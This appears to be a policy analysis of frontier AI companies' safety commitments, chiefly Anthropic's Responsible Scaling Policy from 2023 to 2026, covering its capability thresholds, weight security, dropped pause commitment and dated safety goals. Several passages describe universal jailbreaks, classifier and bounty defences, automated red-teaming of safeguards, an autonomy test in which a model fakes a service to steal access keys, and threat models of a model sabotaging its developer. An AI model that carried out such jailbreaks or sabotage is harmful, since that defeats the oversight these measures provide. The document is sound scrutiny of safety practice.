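The cases can be sorted into the six possible outcomes for a commitment, though some fit more than one.

| Company and promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ten Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | Kept, though some were late or incomplete |
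| IBM and Samsung: the same | Kept in part |
| Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute: the same | Broken |
| xAI: publish a final framework by 10 May 2025 | Kept late |
| Google: report on the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reinterpreted; kept late if public access counts as release |
| Google: explain how outsiders took part in assessing it | Kept late and in part |
| OpenAI: report on the safety of GPT-4.1 | Reinterpreted at most, since the promise probably did not apply |
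| OpenAI: report on the safety of Deep Research | Kept late |
| xAI: disclose the risk assessment for Grok 4 | Broken at release; xAI says it now publishes cards for all its frontier models |
| Meta: report on the safety of Llama 4 | Kept, with little detail |
| Google DeepMind and Meta: pause at dangerous levels | Apparently revised before due |
| Most White House signatories: protect model weights | Impossible to check from outside |

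Companies most often kept promises to publish or join something, especially when doing so was easy and good for their image. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' capabilities and belonged to an information-sharing body. Most of the Seoul signatories eventually wrote a framework. Companies did worse on promises to have something ready at launch or to tell the public who had tested a model. The four leading developers changed promises that could have required them to stop.

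This ranking partly reflects what outsiders can see, since they can notice a missing model card but not a skipped security measure. People also overlook some of the demanding promises that companies kept. The safeguards against biological weapons that several companies added in 2025 attracted far less attention than a late report.

The cases give mixed support to the idea that deadlines help. Most signatories failed to meet at least part of the Seoul commitment by its deadline, and xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. But the deadlines allowed a small watchdog group to identify those lapses within days, and nobody could seriously dispute that the deadlines had passed. The White House and Seoul promises did not specify how soon after a launch a safety report was due. Five months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google and its critics still disagreed about whether the company had broken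 those promises.

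## How did Anthropic carry out its first framework, from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic has left an unusually full record of how it carried out its first framework. It publicly logged its changes and admitted four shortfalls. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the framework at the company, later described how it had affected the staff.

### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built the 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day, which could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines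 and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. In an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it", Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get useful help from it. Anthropic also had to detect misuse automatically and keep records of people's prompts for at least 30 days. If it wasn't ready, it had to pause, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It expected these to be "difficult, binding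 constraints" within a year or two. It released its first model under ASL-3 20 months after publishing the framework.

The policy also required Anthropic to notice in time that a model was approaching ASL-3. The company promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train the same model without any improvement in methods. It aimed to build in a sixfold safety buffer by designing the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. If a model just missed triggering one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next, so Anthropic would still find out before the model reached the dangerous level.

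To test whether a model could act without human help, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a skilled person two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it triggered ASL-3 if it passed half of the tasks.

### The four shortfalls of 2024

Anthropic replaced this policy in October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it reported on its first review of how well it had followed the old policy. The review found four shortfalls, and Anthropic described each on its website, along with what it was doing about it.

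| Rule in 2023 | What Anthropic did | Rule from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished its latest tests three days late | Test after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Test autonomy with tasks like the five listed | Switched to other tasks without first amending the policy | No tests fixed in advance; Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the threshold |
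| Draw out a model's abilities with the best known techniques | Left out some basic techniques | Match the effort that a realistic attacker could make |
| Aim for a sixfold safety buffer | Did not design the tests in one subject to establish the buffer | No fixed buffer; informal forecasts instead |

The three-day delay did no obvious harm, and Anthropic explained that its teams had used the time to improve the tests. Under the new rule, a delay that short would be much less likely to count as a violation, because Anthropic wrote only that testing and the resulting decision should "ideally" finish within about a month of a new assessment coming due. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also objects to the promise to check "routinely" whether six months have passed, and would have preferred a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. Anthropic had complained specifically that frequent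 deadlines crowded out better tests, so it seems to have lengthened the interval because of what it had learned, but it could still have kept the new deadline firm.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the autonomy tasks to "almost certainly change substantially", but it also promised to note any update to the policy in the document before acting on it. These two statements were hard to reconcile. When Anthropic replaced the tasks, it relied on the first, and it later acknowledged that a reader could have relied on the second. This was a mild reinterpretation. Anthropic believes the new tasks were a better measure of the same ability.

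A more serious problem is that some of the tests left out best-of-N sampling, in which testers take several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they have the model reason step by step. Both techniques are simple, and a test without them can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. But a member of its stress-testing team wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, though the models were too far below the thresholds for this to change the result.

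Of the four shortfalls, this one comes closest to drift, because staff ran a less thorough test than the rule required and nothing went wrong. Unlike the helicopter crews over Iraq, they recorded in an internal report what they had left out. The company then told the public and began tracking such gaps systematically.

Anthropic had promised a sixfold buffer, but nobody knew how to maintain one. Anthropic found that the science of testing was too immature to show how far a model was from a threshold, and it had relied on rough predictions. Dropping the buffer was reasonable, but the buffer had made it safe to test only at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic kept that interval. It acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions again if models' abilities stopped improving smoothly.

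Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to keep better track of whether it was following them. Three of the four fixes loosened or removed the rule that Anthropic had not met. The same rewrite also gave the company more to do, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and written reports arguing that each model is safe enough to release. Anthropic judged its own conduct, and outsiders had little means of testing its conclusion that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

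### Building the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said that its models might soon reach the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then decided to give its next top model, Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, the stronger ASL-3 protections whether or not it had established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried before.

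Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described the decision as erring on the side of caution, because the company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The wording describes the danger fairly but suggests more choice than the policy allowed. Whenever Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. By activating the protections, Anthropic therefore kept a costly if-then commitment. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large randomised trial. Anthropic kept the protections anyway. GovAI notes that when the company rewrote the policy that month, it promised to maintain them for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did.

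The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic listed uses in three categories: forbidden, acceptable but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It then had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Making a biological weapon takes many steps and much troubleshooting, so the classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get the model to answer one dangerous question after another, rather than to stop someone from looking up a single fact such as the formula for sarin.

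Other measures covered what the classifiers missed. Slower monitors checked conversations afterwards, and a bounty programme paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to generate many variations of each one and retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biologists, could apply for exemptions.

These safeguards closely match a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding. The plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks. All four were in place seven months later. In Mintzberg's terms, Anthropic realised its intended strategy.

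The safeguards still didn't cover the whole threshold, which includes four kinds of weapon, because the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic kept its reasons for choosing particular threats secret to avoid giving anyone ideas, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge the choice. The requirement for expert testing had also changed since 2023. Experts no longer had to fail outright; it was enough if attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Testers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found ways to fix them. The new standard is more realistic, since the company itself said that no classifier is perfect, but it is also easier to meet than the 2023 version.

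### A policy as a forcing function

Karnofsky's account is that of an insider, and not a neutral one. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after it came out, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite that replaced the original policy, so he had reasons to see that policy as both important and flawed. Outsiders can't check most of what he describes.

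He had hoped from the start that these policies would work as forcing functions, meaning public goals that make a company coordinate and act when it otherwise might not. He thought a commitment could do this without being unbreakable, as long as the company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had itself associated with safety.

In his view this worked for jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. But inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep them fast and cheap, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Others had to get the cloud companies that also sell access to Claude to run the same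 protections. These people reported to different managers, had other priorities and did not all agree about what was dangerous.

The Oakland programme that Pressman and Wildavsky studied stalled because it needed so many agreements, but Anthropic had two advantages. Everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who obstructed it could expect an argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, also took part in the relevant decisions and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, some teams would have cared about jailbreaks and others would not, and the protection would have been weak.

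The written report on the safeguards had a similar effect after the launch. When staff discussed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged careless changes but did not forbid them.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence of how the policy worked, because its details are specific and fit both the public plan and what Anthropic delivered. It is weaker evidence of how much difference the policy made. Other developers also added protections against biological misuse in 2025, so Anthropic might have built something similar under another policy, or under none. Karnofsky is also unsure whether stopping these particular jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got.

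### What did "ASL-3 security" mean?

The policy also spurred work on protecting model weights, but staff disagreed about the goal. According to Karnofsky, some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought ASL-3 did not require this. He considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the looser goal even without its most ambitious new control.

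That control was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and Anthropic would have a better chance of noticing. The limits were still preliminary at launch. Anthropic also required a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, and counted more than 100 new controls in total. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had said the standard would need. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8% and expected it to grow, but it had since hired many people and may have counted differently.

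On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed the security standard to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In a footnote, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so it covers even a careless engineer who can request access.

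Anthropic called the revision minor. It said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also said that relatively few employees could steal the weights, and that the policy's next threshold, for AI that can do the work of a junior researcher, mainly concerned a model sabotaging the company from within, which has little to do with theft.

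There are good objections to this. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered, and a large part of an AI company's technical staff may need to work with such systems. Outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers may also struggle to stop the criminal groups that ASL-3 still covered. Copies of a stolen model may also spread to people who would misuse it, whatever the thief's motive.

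The timing of the change looks worse than the reasoning for it. ASL-3 security was due as soon as Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. If Anthropic reached that point before 14 May, and its security met only the new definition, then it was out of compliance for some days unless it had taken temporary measures. If it reached that point later, Anthropic revised the commitment just before it fell due. The public record doesn't show which happened, or whether Anthropic's security would also have met the old definition.

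Karnofsky's account suggests a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic had an ambiguous standard and, when it had to certify compliance, adopted the easier reading and then wrote it into the standard. This may have been the right decision about security. Karnofsky worries that the focus on protecting model weights had already drawn effort away from duller work that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks. But anyone relying on the earlier text had no warning that the company might read it this way.

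Even with the footnote, informed readers still disagreed two years into the policy about whether it covered theft by staff at Anthropic's largest partners. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that cloud companies store Claude's weights, so the weights are at most as safe as those companies' security. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and some of its cloud providers build competing models, though such a theft would be a serious crime and seems unlikely. An Anthropic employee replied that the case was out of scope because "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorised access, but conceded that this reading might be idiosyncratic and offered to press for clearer wording.

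### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, the newsletter Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which reported that the current policy contained no such definition and accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After publication, Anthropic added that it had defined the capability thresholds that would require ASL-4.

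Both sides were partly right. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define the dangerous capabilities that would put a model at ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. By May 2025 it had published the capabilities, which included giving substantial help to a state's weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI progress. It had also checked Opus 4 and ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. It had not published the warning tests. It had also not said what most of the ASL-4 protections would be, although the 2023 promise had not clearly required this.

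Anthropic dropped its promise about tests on 31 March 2025, according to the policy's changelog, rather than simply letting it lapse in October 2024. The company's stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new promise but not the removal of the old one. Obsolete corrected its article to say that a document linked from the same page did discuss the change.

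Judging by the dates, Anthropic revised the promise before it fell due, or very close to then. The revision came seven weeks before the release, but the promise fell due during training, when tests first showed that a model might be at ASL-3, and outsiders don't know when that was. The company already expected its models to reach the threshold soon. Its reason for the change is plausible, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But Anthropic could still have published the warning tests for each threshold separately. The change shows some signs of learning, but the company made it late and announced it poorly.

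Karnofsky found that the urgency of the ASL-3 work inside the company did not carry over to ASL-4. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need this within two years. He saw no plausible way to do it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security step by step and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He also worried about the pressure an unreachable goal put on judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

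Besides achievability, planning may also help explain the difference between ASL-3 and ASL-4. Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 safeguards in some detail seven months ahead, so each department could see what it had to build. It never had a plan like that for ASL-4, so departments had much less to start on.

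## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment, and what has it done since?

GovAI notes that Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. By early 2026, the safeguards it needed were those for ASL-4, and Karnofsky thought building them would require a long pause. Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment.

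### What version 3.0 changed

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now gives two lists of safety measures. The first contains measures it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The lists differ most for AI that can dramatically speed up research. For such AI, the industry list calls for a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. It also calls for controls on insiders that would hold even against the company's chief executive. Anthropic's list has research projects on extreme security, a central record of AI development that AI systems search for signs of theft or sabotage, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and Risk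 Reports that outsiders review. Like the chemical industry's codes, Anthropic's list commits it to doing this work but not to reaching any particular level of protection.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy. It also kept its promise not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

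The main additions were the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if those models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead when the overall risk is high, it must also report what it has done to alert the public and to push for regulation.

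An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. The requirements apply to "highly capable" models, currently those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

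Anthropic is therefore committed to delaying when it is far ahead or when all its rivals are careful. It has no such commitment in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which many outsiders would most want somebody to slow down. OpenAI, by contrast, starts with a requirement, and its competitor clause lets it lower that requirement if a rival behaves badly.

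### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its announcement, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong with the original plan. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they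 finish. Governments had also moved slowly and prioritized economic competition.

Anthropic thought some of the later safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. Its example was SL5, the highest security level defined by RAND, an American research institute. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". But the security that Anthropic recommends for automated research is roughly SL4, one level lower, which weakens the example. Even if SL4 would also have taken a long pause to reach, a pause commitment is meant for that situation.

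Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It said it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose, and chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". By its own account, then, Anthropic revised its commitments before they came due. Openly deleting a promise was better than keeping one that had lost its meaning, because readers could at least tell what Anthropic was still committed to.

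### Had the promise been unconditional?

Critics can cite Anthropic's own statements against it. In version 3.0 the company describes its earlier policy as a commitment to bring the risk from its models down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In 2023 it had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. An employee, customer or lawmaker who read these commitments could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic, which already knew it had rivals, had considered what it would lose by pausing while they continued.

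Under the earlier text, pausing was the rule, with one exception. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so endangered the world. Version 3.0 reversed the rule, and Anthropic may now continue unless one of the two conditions in the appendix holds.

Some of Anthropic's reasons rested on information it could not have had in 2023, namely how ambiguous its biology tests would be and how little governments would do. These findings support rewriting the thresholds and pressing harder for regulation. They are a weaker reason to drop the pause commitment, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is also a reason for caution, as Anthropic had argued when it activated ASL-3.

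Anthropic was also getting closer to its thresholds when it made the change. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating the work of junior researchers. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous Opus. ASL-4 protections depended on a higher threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and Anthropic did not think its models had reached that one.

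### Eight dated goals

The Roadmap is a small test of whether public goals with dates get results. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it couldn't achieve it. Anthropic publishes the current goals on its website with a dated log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the wording of those it has closed or changed. Together they list eight goals from February 2026.

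| Goal | Target date | Outcome, as Anthropic reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
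| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October |

Anthropic has completed four of the eight goals and retired one that it had only partly achieved. The other three are not yet due. Of the four completed goals, it finished one almost three months early and another three days early. The log doesn't give exact completion dates for the other two, but Anthropic finished both within about a week of the target date.

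**Finding jailbreaks** is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards and compared it with the outsiders who had tried to break its biological weapons classifiers for a reward between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight dangerous questions with three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human attempt on 23 of the 24 pairs and tied on the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, which the reported comparison did not cover, and Anthropic had not published a fuller account as of October.

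**Extreme security.** Starting the moonshot projects was easy, so the follow-up goals that Anthropic set on 2 April are a better test of whether it follows through. In one project, staff would build a small imitation of the company's systems under extreme security to find out how much the security measures would slow their work. They had until 15 May to list the components needed and estimate costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that it could put more people on general security improvements. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

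In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this project. Staff had built prototypes and listed the controls they needed, but had not focused on physical security, which the project was supposed to include. The company planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, so it seems to have become less sceptical after doing the work. Anthropic completed a second project by the original deadline. That project produced a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, which would expose an attacker who had tampered with the model.

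The postponement is a case of revising a commitment before it was due, but a fairly benign one. Anthropic announced it in advance, gave a safety-related reason, and met the new date. Outsiders can't judge whether the other security work was a better use of people's time, because the company keeps many details of that work secret.

**Customers' data.** Some customers pay for a service in which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its report on the problem on time, and then had six weeks to either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one, because it had started a major project on the subject and thought its other internal processes would keep the work moving without a public deadline. This met the exact terms of the original goal, which allowed either answer, but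 left outsiders with nothing to check.

Anthropic had made four promises related to Claude's constitution, its published description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. It reported that it had kept the public version up to date and had systematically tested the behaviour of every model it assessed, as promised. It had also reviewed a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Finally, it had challenged its own arguments that Claude is well behaved, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

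Stopping a review that finds nothing is reasonable, and Anthropic ran the review once more before retiring the goal and again found nothing. It gave no comparable reason for falling short on testing its own arguments. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due, so the goal counts as partly kept rather than revised before the deadline. The company did not set a new dated alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most useful. It kept only a promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a new version.

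Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals, though it did not give itself full marks. The target dates appear to have mattered, since it finished most of the work close to them, but there are no undated goals to compare these with, so staff might have finished just as quickly without the dates. The goals took up people's time, but none required Anthropic to withhold a product or stop training a model, so meeting them is little evidence of whether the company would have kept its old promise to pause.

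In October Anthropic added two policy goals. One is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. Anthropic can hardly fail this goal, because either document would meet it.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic has amended the policy several times since February. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the threshold for automated research refers to AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. The earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which is probably easier to achieve because progress also depends on things such as computing power. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 strengthened the trust's role in outside reviews, and version 3.3, in May, revised the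 threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, according to Anthropic's changelog.

The research threshold became important in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined the threshold was met.

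Anthropic based this finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This provision is sensible, since the research behind a trend is already over by the time the trend is visible in test results. But outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

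The company might have acted sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

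Meeting the threshold activated the part of the policy on automated research. Anthropic now has to carry out its own list of measures for that threshold, but the list does not require it to stop training in the meantime. Anthropic had thought in its Roadmap that AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027, and had expected to finish most of its safety goals by then. Three weeks before the announcement, the monitoring of AI development and the automated investigation of attacks were both still unfinished.

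Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model dramatically accelerated AI progress before ASL-4 protections were ready. Anthropic deleted that commitment less than nine months before it might have required a pause. The comparison between the old threshold and the new finding is inexact because the thresholds are worded differently and the finding rests partly on forecasts.

### Did the policy require the six-week delay?

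On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, moved from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values, and could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, which he described as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

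Some news reports confused this delay with two others that Amodei mentioned. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. He said it had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

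The published policy does not appear to have required the delay in training. The only duties to delay in Version 3.0 are the two in its appendix. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic is unlikely to have had such evidence, because OpenAI had given one of its own models its highest risk rating in September. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can contain catastrophic risk, and nothing in the announcement suggested that Anthropic had that evidence.

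The later amendments do not seem to have added such a duty either. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. They concern two capability thresholds, the period each report covers, redactions, and how the company governs and reviews the reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral".

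It is less clear whether the policy required the pause on releases. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, so the policy may have required it to wait if the inadequate classifiers were part of those protections. Amodei's description is too general to show whether they were.

In Mintzberg's terms, the training delay is an emergent part of Anthropic's strategy, because Amodei intended it but it was not in the company's written plan. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February, then held back training for six weeks in November anyway. This does not contradict its February argument, which was against binding itself to a pause of unknown length.

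This kind of delay gives outsiders less to rely on than an if-then commitment would, because Anthropic had not published beforehand what would trigger it, and outsiders have no stated test for when it should end. The company also began trialling a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can abandon them without amending its policy. In Mirabeau's study, new practices tended to last only once their backers had built them into the organisation's structure.

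### The critics and Amodei's reply

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Nobel laureates.

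Some of the critics have ties to Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't make their criticism wrong. The signatories include people with very different interests, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the newsletter, has also advised xAI.

Anthropic can fairly be said to have weakened its pause commitment, but not quietly, at least in February, when it published a long explanation with the new text. "Quietly" better describes how Anthropic deleted its promise about ASL-4 warning tests in 2025, without mentioning the deletion in its summary of the changes. The word also partly fits the November finding, which Zinner could find in the prospectus but not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

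Other critics objected to Anthropic's role more than to its wording. In September, Amodei (2026) had already called for slower progress, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety.

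In his November essay, Amodei replied that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His examples of "costly delays" were the paused releases and the restricted internal use. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. He argued that such choices put pressure on rivals. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

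Amodei acknowledged that this strategy involves a trade-off, because a company influences its rivals more when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off is a bad one if the safety practices at the top are still inadequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

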